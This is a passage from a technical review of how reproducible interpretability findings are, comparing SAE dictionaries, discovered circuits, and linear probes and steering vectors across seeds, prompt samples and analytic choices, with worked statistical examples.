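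### Three other ways to raise agreement

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose an alternative in *Aligned Training*. In trained SAEs, the dot product $e \cdot d$ of a feature's encoder row $e$ and decoder direction $d$ tends to cluster near one or zero. Features with a product near zero are usually harder to interpret and harder to find again in another SAE.

A simple case shows why one is the natural value. If a single feature reconstructs an activation $h$ exactly, without biases, then $h = (e \cdot h)\,d$. Since $h$ is a multiple of $d$, this is possible only if $e \cdot d = 1$. Aligned training forces every feature to meet this condition by computing the encoder row from a freely trained vector $a$:

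$$e = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d.$$

Dead features fell from about 20% to nearly zero in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, and reconstruction generally improved. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with different seeds also agreed more throughout training. Part of this gain may come from having fewer dead features, so a separate agreement score for live features would help. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the gain to a smaller space of possible solutions, but the condition fixes only one of the 2,304 numbers in each encoder row, so it may work mainly by changing the course of training.

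Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, called weight regularization, to TopK SAEs. In their language-model experiments the decoder directions have a fixed length, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. It shrinks the encoder rows of weakly used features until those features die, which leaves the smaller, more reproducible dictionary described earlier.

Jedryszek and Crook also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures cover only features for which a language model could write a valid description. All 300 features sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0%.

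Consistent sparse dictionary learning, the method that *Beyond SAEs* proposes, removes the encoder. An ordinary encoder has to estimate all the feature strengths in one step, and poor estimates lead to poor updates of the dictionary. The new method instead searches for the best strengths $z$ for each activation by reducing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - W_{dec}z - b_{dec}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad z_i \geq 0,$$

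in 30 steps. It then recalculates the nonzero strengths without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and updates the dictionary. An additional penalty discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

| Method | Agreement between runs | Main cost | Starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned training | Higher than standard TopK throughout training (shown only as a curve) | Almost no extra computation | Different seeds |
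| Weight regularization | Strictly shared live features rise from under 2% to about 35% | About 90% of features die | Different seeds |
| Consistent sparse dictionary learning | Average matched cosine of 0.84, against about 0.71 for six other types of SAE | 8 to 10 times TopK's training time, and about 20 times its time to process an activation afterwards | Different initial weights and data orders |

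Weight regularization is sometimes combined with "tied initialization", which copies the encoder's starting weights to the decoder within one run. Different runs still start from different weights, so tied initialization does not give them a shared starting point.

Consistent sparse dictionary learning has the clearest evidence of convergence, since its runs on four image and language models varied both the starting weights and the data order. But its lead over the best competing SAE type was only 1.9%, and tuning may have helped it. Among settings near the target sparsity, the researchers chose its sparsity penalty for high agreement and few dead or duplicate features, whereas the target directly determined TopK's $k$. They left out archetypal SAEs because they couldn't get stable results from them.

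### Whether closer agreement means better features

Results on artificial data give some support for using agreement between runs to judge whether a method has recovered the true features. *Beyond SAEs* trained seven methods on data generated from known dictionaries, varying the number of features and how unevenly they occurred. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true features. The runs started independently, and there is no evidence that the correlation would hold if they shared a starting point.

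Runs of a method can also agree because the method leaves little room for its results to vary. Convex NMF had the highest agreement in Fel and colleagues' table, at 0.933, but scored 76.5% on the DINOv2 collages, below the TopK SAE, whose agreement was 0.542. Principal component analysis, which always gives the same directions for the same data (apart from their sign), scored 79.8%.

Duplicate features can also raise agreement, so choosing the dictionary with the highest agreement can mean choosing a more redundant one. When *Beyond SAEs* left out the penalty on similar features, the average matched cosine on Pythia-160M was 0.84, but 3,191 of the 12,288 features were near-copies of others. With the penalty, there were no duplicates and agreement fell to 0.81.

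Single features in the more reproducible dictionaries were also no more informative about text. *Beyond SAEs* tested how well the best single feature predicted the answers to 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The new method averaged 0.73 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for TopK.

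## Circuits found again from new prompts and new settings

SAE dictionaries differ between runs even on the same data, because training starts from random weights. Most circuit discovery methods have no random start, so they find a different circuit only when the prompts or the researcher's choices change.

### How a small change in score changes the circuit

Because a circuit rests on edge scores averaged over a sample of prompts, Méloux and colleagues treat it as a statistical estimate. For a prompt $x$ and an altered version $x'$, such as the same sentence with other names, the score of an edge $e$ is

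$$S(e,x,x') = M(x;\ e \leftarrow x') - M(x)$$

Here $M$ measures the behaviour, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The notation $e \leftarrow x'$ means that only edge $e$ takes its value from the altered prompt. Researchers rank the edges by the absolute value of their average effect over $n$ prompts.

If an edge's score has standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across prompts, its average over $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation that estimates every edge's effect from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation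 equal to the mean gives 10%. At these values, EAP would need four times as many prompts as exact scoring to reach the same precision, and extra prompts would not remove any systematic error in the approximation.

An error of a few percent matters most for edges near the cut-off. Suppose a researcher keeps the top three of five edges:

| Edge | Average score, first sample | Average score, second sample |
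|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| E | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The first circuit has edges A, B and C, and the second has edges A, B and D. No score changed by more than 0.03, but the circuits share only two of the four edges found in total, a Jaccard index of 0.5.

The same arithmetic works for larger circuits. Suppose a circuit has 200 edges, of which 100 are safely above the cut-off and the other 100 come from a group of 200 near-ties. If each run in effect picks 100 of those 200 at random, two runs share 150 edges on average, and their Jaccard index is about 150/250 = 0.6. If only 40 of the circuit's edges come from near-ties, chosen from a group of 80, the index is about 0.82. A middling Jaccard index can therefore result from a stable core with arbitrary choices near the cut-off or from moderate disagreement across the whole circuit,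 and the index alone doesn't show which.

### New prompts for the same task

Méloux and colleagues measured how much this happens on indirect object identification and two other tasks. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. In "greater-than", it has to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. To find the circuits, they used EAP-IG, which averages the gradients over several points between the altered and the original prompt.

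They compared circuits from 100 bootstrap datasets, from fresh datasets of the same kind, and from paraphrased prompts. These are the mean Jaccard indices:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
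| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The averages in the last row cover different sets of tasks. On the five combinations tested in all three ways, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap between bootstrap and the other two is wider than in the last row. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on agreement are also somewhat suspect. Méloux and colleagues report that those circuits have zero divergence from the full model's output probabilities but give different answers on 6% to 8% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile.

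Duplicate prompts may explain why a bootstrap dataset produces less agreement than an entirely new one. Drawing $n$ prompts with replacement from $n$ misses any given prompt with probability $(1-1/n)^n \approx 0.37$, so about 63% of the original prompts appear. Some appear three or four times, which gives an unusual prompt three or four times its original weight in the averages.

For a plain average, though, duplicate prompts in bootstrap datasets shouldn't lower agreement below that of fresh datasets. The difference between the averages of two bootstrap datasets has a variance of about $2\sigma_e^2/n$, the same as for two fresh datasets of the same size drawn from the same source. Duplicates could do more harm in steps that are not averages, such as taking a median or checking the circuit against the same repeated prompts.

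For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, circuits from bootstrap datasets gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, and circuits from fresh datasets on only 15%. Duplicates alone are unlikely to cause this difference, so the two conditions probably differ in something else as well. The original dataset may have been smaller or more varied than the fresh ones. Méloux and colleagues conclude that sampling noise changes individual edges, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But fresh datasets contain sampling noise too, so that explanation is incomplete. A cleaner comparison would use samples drawn without replacement, with the same size and source as the fresh datasets.

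Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets exceeds 0.8. They describe this threshold as tentative and do not derive it. Two circuits of equal size must share about 89% of their edges to reach it. In the table above, only GPT-2 small on agreement passes. Replacing one edge in a five-edge circuit gives an index of 4/6 = 0.67, which fails, while a 500-edge circuit can have 50 edges replaced and still pass.

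### New settings for the same prompts

Changing the settings can leave even less overlap. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each circuit with the median one. On the greater-than task, one configuration combined scores with a median instead of a sum, and replaced a removed edge with its value on the altered prompt instead of an average. The resulting circuit had 10 edges and shared three with the 28-edge median circuit, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. On the indirect-object task, a variant of EAP-IG that uses gradients from only the two end points gave a nine-edge circuit that shared one edge with the six-edge median circuit, for an index of 0.071.

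These circuits are so small that one more shared edge in the second comparison would have doubled the index to 0.15. The seven indirect-object circuits also each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how the model performs the task. The greater-than circuits are more informative because six of the seven had error rates of 19% or 20%, so a researcher couldn't use the error rate to choose between them.

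Even when these choices vary, the circuits stay within a small part of the model. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small while varying many settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The most common edge, from the eleventh layer's MLP to the output, appeared in 92%. An edge that recurs across many settings is a safer finding than any single circuit.

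### A better score for each edge

Some of the variation comes from the approximation, and a more accurate score could reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose replacing the score in EAP-IG with conductance. Both methods move the input from the altered prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. Let $a^k$ be the edge's value at step $k$ and $g^k$ the gradient of the output with respect to it. The two scores are

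$$I_{IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad I_{cond} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient, while conductance multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step. Suppose the edge's value goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and then to 1.0, and the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The edge raises the output by $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$, which matches conductance. EAP-IG gives $1.0 \times 1 = 1.0$, because it applies the second gradient to half of the change, although only a tenth of the change happened in the second step.

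Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate contributions, conductance ranks those contributions in the same order as replacing each one in turn would. EAP-IG can get the order wrong. The theorem doesn't cover edges whose effects depend on each other, which are common in language models.

To test stability, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts without replacement from about 10,000, separately for each prompt template. Across four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and the three tasks that Méloux and colleagues used, circuits from conductance overlapped between samples about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. Circuits from the two methods reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Four samples give only six pairs per setting, and the pairs aren't independent, so small differences between the methods are uncertain. The result supports using conductance,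 since it takes about as much compute as EAP-IG.

Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit's measured quality can vary widely between prompts. Much of the variation comes from the usual score, which divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect, with 1 as the ideal. If the full model barely responds to the altered prompt, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become very large. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed the ideal by 0.27, while a larger one missed it by about 80.

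### Templates that evoke different circuits

Better scoring can't make circuits agree if the model uses different edges for different prompts. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 single prompts, using several templates for the same task. In GPT-2 small on the agreement task, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely overlapped between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks.

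This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts, because their circuits average over a whole dataset, and averages can hide differences between single prompts. A circuit for a mixture of templates may match none of them closely, and its edges can change when the mixture does. Reporting a circuit for each template would avoid this.

Wu and colleagues go further. They argue that because a task has countless phrasings, finding one complete circuit for it may be impossible, and changing a model's behaviour through a known circuit may fail on new phrasings. In one of their examples, a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones on another prompt. They also examined models trained to have few nonzero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped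 more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the sparser models may have been reusing the same parts for everything.

Low overlap between the circuits found from two templates is weak evidence that the model uses a different algorithm for each, though, because a pruning method can return different edges for the same computation. Deciding between these explanations requires testing one template's circuit on the other template's prompts.

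### Keeping only the components that recur

A researcher can also run discovery many times and keep what recurs. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make this a procedure with a guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, run a discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and rule it out if it is absent from more than that share. They also leave out components that meet neither condition, which count as undecided. In their main image experiments, $p$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.95.

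The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. An edit can affect a run only if the run keeps the edited example, which happens with probability $1-p$. With $r$ edits, a component's share can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ still has a majority as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 0.5.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$ this holds for one edit but not for two.

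Anani and colleagues state that the circuit stays unchanged within this limit, but they prove only that the majority stays the same. With one edit, a component's share could fall from 0.96 to 0.56. It would still have a majority but miss the 0.95 threshold, so a new run of the full procedure would drop it. The guarantee rules out a change from "in" to "out", but not from "in" to "undecided".

For GPT-2 small, they report guarantees for 8 to 59 edits with 100 prompts. The largest guarantees need $p = 0.99$, which leaves one prompt per run on average. About 37% of runs would contain no prompts ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), so these guarantees depend on how the procedure handles an empty dataset.

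In practice the procedure is very repeatable. Anani and colleagues ran it with 40 seeds on 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the mean Jaccard index was 0.973. This number isn't comparable with the 0.56 from language models. The seeds appear to change only which images each run deletes, while the 50 images per class stay the same. With 1,000 runs, a share near 0.95 has a standard error of 0.007, so few components can cross the threshold from one seed to another. More runs would push the agreement closer to 1 without revealing anything new about the model. The chance level is also much higher. If a circuit keeps a third of the components, as their most accurate ImageNet circuits do, two random circuits of that size would have a Jaccard index of 0.2.

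In a harder test, they found each circuit again from a shifted set of images, such as objects in unusual surroundings. The certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones. On prompts of the original kind, certified circuits in GPT-2 small matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

The accuracy figures for images need care because each class's circuit is tested only on images of that class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% as a crocodile circuit. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model scored 7%, so the circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour on these photographs.

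### Whether different circuits do the same job

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Suppose a model sends the answer to its output along two parallel paths, and either is enough. Removing one path leaves the output intact, so a pruning method discards whichever it tests first. It then keeps the other because the answer now depends on it. A slight change in the prompts can switch which path is removed, and the two runs then return circuits with no edges in common.

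Such redundancy seems to be widespread. Senthil Kumar removed single edges from ordinary circuits and counted how many removals lowered accuracy by at least five points. In the median circuit, none did. He could test every subset of 19 of his condensed circuits, and 11 of them had no smaller subset that worked. Having no smaller working subset doesn't make a circuit unique, because a different set of edges elsewhere in the model could work as well. He notes that his three seeds "test stability, not uniqueness".

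Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task whose mechanism should stay the same when the prompts change. Each prompt lists five random words, a target word, ten more words, and the first five again, and the model should then repeat the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They found circuits with ACDC, which goes through the edges one at a time and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. They ran it on three draws of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

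The overlap between circuits from different bands was 0.76 in the smallest model and only 0.37 in the largest, which has 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band, found with new prompts, overlapped by only 0.39, which is the noise floor for the comparison. The overlap between bands is about 0.02 below that floor. This difference is statistically detectable but accounts for very little of the low overlap, so the 0.37 alone is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words in different ways.

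Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on prompts from another draw of the same band, and its accuracy was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own draw, although in the largest model only 21% to 27% of the edges had appeared in all three draws. Together, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. Edges found in only one band helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

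Transfer was less complete between bands. In the largest model, circuits from common words scored 71.7% on rare words, while circuits from rare words scored 92.1% on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and it mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement. On that task, too, the circuits had different edges, transferred broadly and shared a pool of edges that accounted for nearly all of their performance. "Equivalent" therefore describes circuits from new draws within one band better than circuits from different bands.

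To check that the test does not always find equivalence, the researchers also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. Six networks passed a separate check that the rules relied on different components. In these, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but two mechanisms that share most of their components would be harder to tell apart.

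How researchers run a circuit also affects the result. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges that the method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, so it can make an incomplete circuit look sufficient. They also found that, in the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as the ACDC ones were correct on at most 15% of prompts. Some of the disagreement between EAP-IG circuits elsewhere may therefore be between circuits that don't work.

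### Seven choices on one task

Mahale varied the analysis as well as the prompts and reached a much less reassuring conclusion. The study uses indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and crosses seven choices: the discovery objective, the replacement value for a removed edge, the method of altering prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the seed that samples the prompts. Every option comes from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main runs.

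The plan had 18,480 combinations. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each gave a usable circuit. Mahale discarded 78% of the combinations that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much worse the model performs without it.

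Mahale is interested in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and therefore used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components take part. The most common claim, from 41% of combinations, was that the behaviour arises in the early layers and involves many components. The next most common, from 28%, was that it arises in the late layers and involves few. If two analysts picked combinations at random, their claims would differ 73% of the time.

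Mahale then asked how far this rate would fall if everyone agreed on one of the choices:

| Choice that everyone makes alike | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement value | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Way of altering prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

Fixing the seed reduces disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This rules out a seed that pushes the claim in the same direction under all settings, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of changing only the seed while keeping all the settings. If the seed affected each combination of settings unpredictably, two analysts with the same seed and different settings would disagree just as often as before, and the table would show almost no effect. Comparing only combinations that differ in nothing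 but the seed would measure this directly and would be closer to what Méloux and colleagues did with their bootstrap datasets.

Circuit size has a larger effect than any choice in the table. The circuits have between 10 and 10,000 edges, and even nested circuits of those two sizes would have a Jaccard index of 0.001. Based on the number of circuits Mahale lists for each size, the larger circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the smaller in 47% of all pairs. These pairs cannot have an index above 0.04, which is also the median over all pairs. So the low median mostly reflects the spread of sizes, and it doesn't show that analysts find unrelated edges when they look for circuits of similar size.

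Because circuit size distorts the claims, Mahale dropped size from them and compared only circuits of equal size. The claims then differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about location, but two analysts would still often name different layers.

Even the 27% comes largely from circuits that can't do the task. The rate is almost the same, 27.5%, when the claim keeps its size category and the circuits have equal size. In Mahale's breakdown of that rate by size, pairs of ten-edge circuits account for about 87% of the disagreements. Circuits of that size answer about 51% of prompts correctly, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. In Mahale's defence, these circuits passed a threshold rule that an analyst could reasonably adopt, and a rule that accepts them is a problem for anyone who relies on the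 resulting claim.

### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale considered the possibility that all these circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found, and rejected it with Cohen's kappa. Kappa compares how often two circuits succeed or fail on the same prompts ($p_o$) with how often they would do so if their errors were independent ($p_e$):

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

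Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, and independent errors would produce about 59.7%, so kappa is only 0.015.

However, a low kappa doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. Suppose two circuits each answer 95% of prompts correctly and fail independently on the other 5%. They agree on 90.5% of prompts and transfer perfectly between datasets, but their kappa is zero. Mahale's larger circuits show a similar pattern, with accuracy up to 95%, agreement up to 92%, and kappa no higher than 0.047.

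The circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues may also have a low kappa. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Their average accuracies were 86% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 76% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were independent. The high agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond the accuracies.

One reason may be that a pruned circuit makes errors that the original model doesn't. Senthil Kumar tested whether circuits could predict which prompts the original model would get wrong. Ordinary circuits scored only 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. If most of a circuit's errors come from missing edges rather than from the mechanism, two incomplete copies of the same mechanism would fail on different prompts.

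The designs also differ in what they let into the comparison:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What changes | Prompts and word frequency | Prompts and six analytic choices |
| Circuit size | One pruning threshold per model | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's, except in the smallest model | From guessing to 95% |
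| Test of function | Accuracy on another run's prompts | Success on the same prompts, corrected for chance |
| Result | Nearly equal accuracy across draws | Nearly unrelated errors |

Bayat Makou and colleagues compare working circuits from one method and find that they can differ in most of their edges yet perform the task equally well. Mahale compares everything that a set of defensible procedures returns and finds that the procedures do not all support the same claim about the model. These findings can both be true. The first design suits an analyst who wants to know whether a behaviour has one mechanism, while Mahale's result is a concern for anyone who has to sign a statement naming the early layers.

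Neither design has been tested on a large model or an open-ended task. The largest language model in these experiments has 4 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks have a single-token answer and an altered prompt that lines up with the original word for word. Agreement may be worse for larger models and open-ended tasks. In the copying task, overlap within a band fell from 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.39 in the largest, although the decline was not steady and the larger models have many more edges to choose from. Mahale has planned a smaller version of the grid on Pythia-160M, with the criteria for a successful replication fixed in advance. Excluding the circuits from such a grid that fail the task, then running the transfer test on the rest, would show whether different analytic choices lead to different mechanisms or only to different edges.

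## Probes and steering vectors fitted to different samples

As with circuits, differences between runs of linear probes and most steering vectors usually come from different examples rather than different random starts. Probes and steering vectors are simpler than circuits, since each is a single direction. For the most common kind of steering vector, a short formula predicts how closely vectors fitted to two samples should agree.

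### One minimum for each sample

A linear probe turns an activation $h$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

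where $y_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on the label of example $i$. The sum is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The last term, an L2 penalty, favours small weights.

This loss has only one minimum. Halfway between any two different weight vectors, the first term is never higher than the average of its values at the two vectors, and the penalty is always lower than its average. If both vectors reached the minimum, the halfway point would have an even lower loss, which is impossible. So a probe with an L2 penalty depends only on its examples and settings, not on its starting weights.

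The argument assumes that training reaches the minimum. Mehrafarin and Konstas stop only when every component of the gradient is below one millionth. Khatri describes no penalty and stops training when the loss on separate validation examples no longer improves, so a new seed could slightly change even Khatri's linear probes. Khatri also trained multilayer probes, which have one or three layers of 256 hidden units between the activation and the prediction. Their loss has many minima, so the seed matters more. They also have no single direction, so researchers have to compare their predictions instead.

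Similarly, researchers can compute a steering vector as a difference of means, which involves no training, or optimize one by starting from an arbitrary vector and adjusting it until the model produces the desired responses. If some component of the vector barely affects the later layers, training may leave it close to its starting value. Two optimized vectors could then point in different directions and still have the same effect.

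### Accuracy, predictions and direction

Two probes can have the same accuracy but get different examples right. If each is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. Two probes can also classify nearly every example the same way and still point in different directions.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten linear probes to the activations of a small Gemma 3 model. They trained each probe to detect toxicity in the model's responses to toxic internet comments, using 500 responses that no other probe was trained on. The cosine similarity between pairs of probe weight vectors averaged only 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33.

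These values are well above chance, since random directions in a space this large would almost always have a cosine within 0.06 of zero. If the ten probes are independent noisy versions of one common direction, each has a cosine of about 0.5 with that direction, because two such probes would have a cosine of about $0.5^2 = 0.25$ with each other. The average of all ten would have a cosine of about 0.88 with the common direction.

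The probes nevertheless performed well. On a fine-tuned version of the model, separately fitted probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97. (AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random toxic response a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

Wehner and Fritz partly attribute the low cosines to training that ends in different local minima. But their probes use an L2 penalty, so each sample has only one minimum, and that minimum must differ between samples. Each probe was also probably trained on little more than 100 toxic examples, because only about 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

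To see how such different directions can perform equally well, compare the scores that two probes $w$ and $w'$ give to the same activations. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w'}{\sqrt{(w^\top \Sigma\, w)(w'^\top \Sigma\, w')}}.$$

Suppose an activation has two independent entries with variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine similarity of −0.6, but their scores have a correlation of 96/104 = 0.92. The scores agree closely because the probes differ only in their weight on the second entry, which varies much less than the first.

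Two probes can also have a high cosine but strongly negatively correlated scores. If two uncorrelated entries have variances of 1 and 10,000, the probes (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) have a cosine of 0.995 and a score correlation of −0.92. Rescaling every entry to the same variance before fitting, as Wehner and Fritz do, prevents this extreme case, but correlations between entries can still make the cosine differ from the score correlation. The cosine between probes is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their predictions.

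### The effect of numerical precision

In Khatri's test of rounding, when the probes read the twentieth generated token, their accuracy differed between two runs by an average of 0.31 points, but 2.76% of their classifications changed. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy because they went both ways in nearly equal numbers (6,671 and 6,813).

How much the activations change depends on the number format. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size typically moved the activations of the two larger models by about 1% of their length. Float16 keeps three more binary digits, which should make rounding errors $2^3 = 8$ times smaller, and the measured changes were 7.7 to 7.8 times smaller. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 classifications.

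This noise affects probes less than it affects the model's output. On prompts, a new batch size in bfloat16 changed 0.14% of the probes' classifications but 2.1% of the model's first generated tokens. By the twentieth token, 25% of the texts differed between the runs. A probe has only two options, and they are usually far apart, whereas the model has about 100,000 possible tokens, and the top two are often nearly tied.

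Rounding adds very little to the noise floor for a probe that reads only the prompt, since accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 points in 1,392 comparisons. For a probe that reads generated text, the main remedy is to keep the text the same, for example by saving it and recomputing all the activations under one configuration.

### Probe weights and the concept's own direction

Probe weights vary between samples partly because they both detect the concept and cancel noise that would otherwise obscure it. Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014, and Mehrafarin and Konstas apply it to language models.

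In a two-neuron example, the first neuron equals $s + e$, where $s$ is +1 or −1 depending on the concept and $e$ is noise, and the second equals $e$. The best linear probe subtracts the second neuron from the first, which leaves $s$. Its weights are (1, −1), but the concept's direction is (1, 0) because the concept changes only the first neuron. A researcher who read the weights as the concept's direction would wrongly conclude that the second neuron represents the concept's opposite.

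Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations recovers the concept's direction. If the noise has variance $v$, then

$$\text{Cov}(h)\,w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+v & v \\ v & v \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is called the probe's activation pattern. Here it points from the average activation of one class to that of the other, as a difference-of-means steering vector does by definition.

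Mehrafarin and Konstas compared weights, patterns and class-mean differences in a study of written-out reasoning. They took the activation at each token of a model's reasoning and inserted it into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. The probes predicted whether the inserted activation would lead to the correct answer. They used 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B).

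The pattern and the class-mean difference were nearly the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights were much less similar to the pattern, with a median cosine of 0.30 on Llama and 0.23 on Qwen.

The weights also varied more between samples than the patterns or the class-mean differences did. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided each task's questions into five parts and fitted the probe five times, leaving out a different part each time. For each task, they compared the two least similar of the five versions. The median cosine of these pairs was 0.82 on Llama and 0.84 on Qwen for the weights, but 0.99 for both the patterns and the class-mean differences. Although the weights changed, AUROC still varied little across the five parts, with a median standard deviation of 0.011.

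This is probably because cancelling noise requires an accurate estimate of how the neurons vary together. With thousands of dimensions, that means estimating millions of covariances, whereas a class mean requires only one average per dimension. The penalty's strength may also add to the variation, because the researchers chose it separately for each version.

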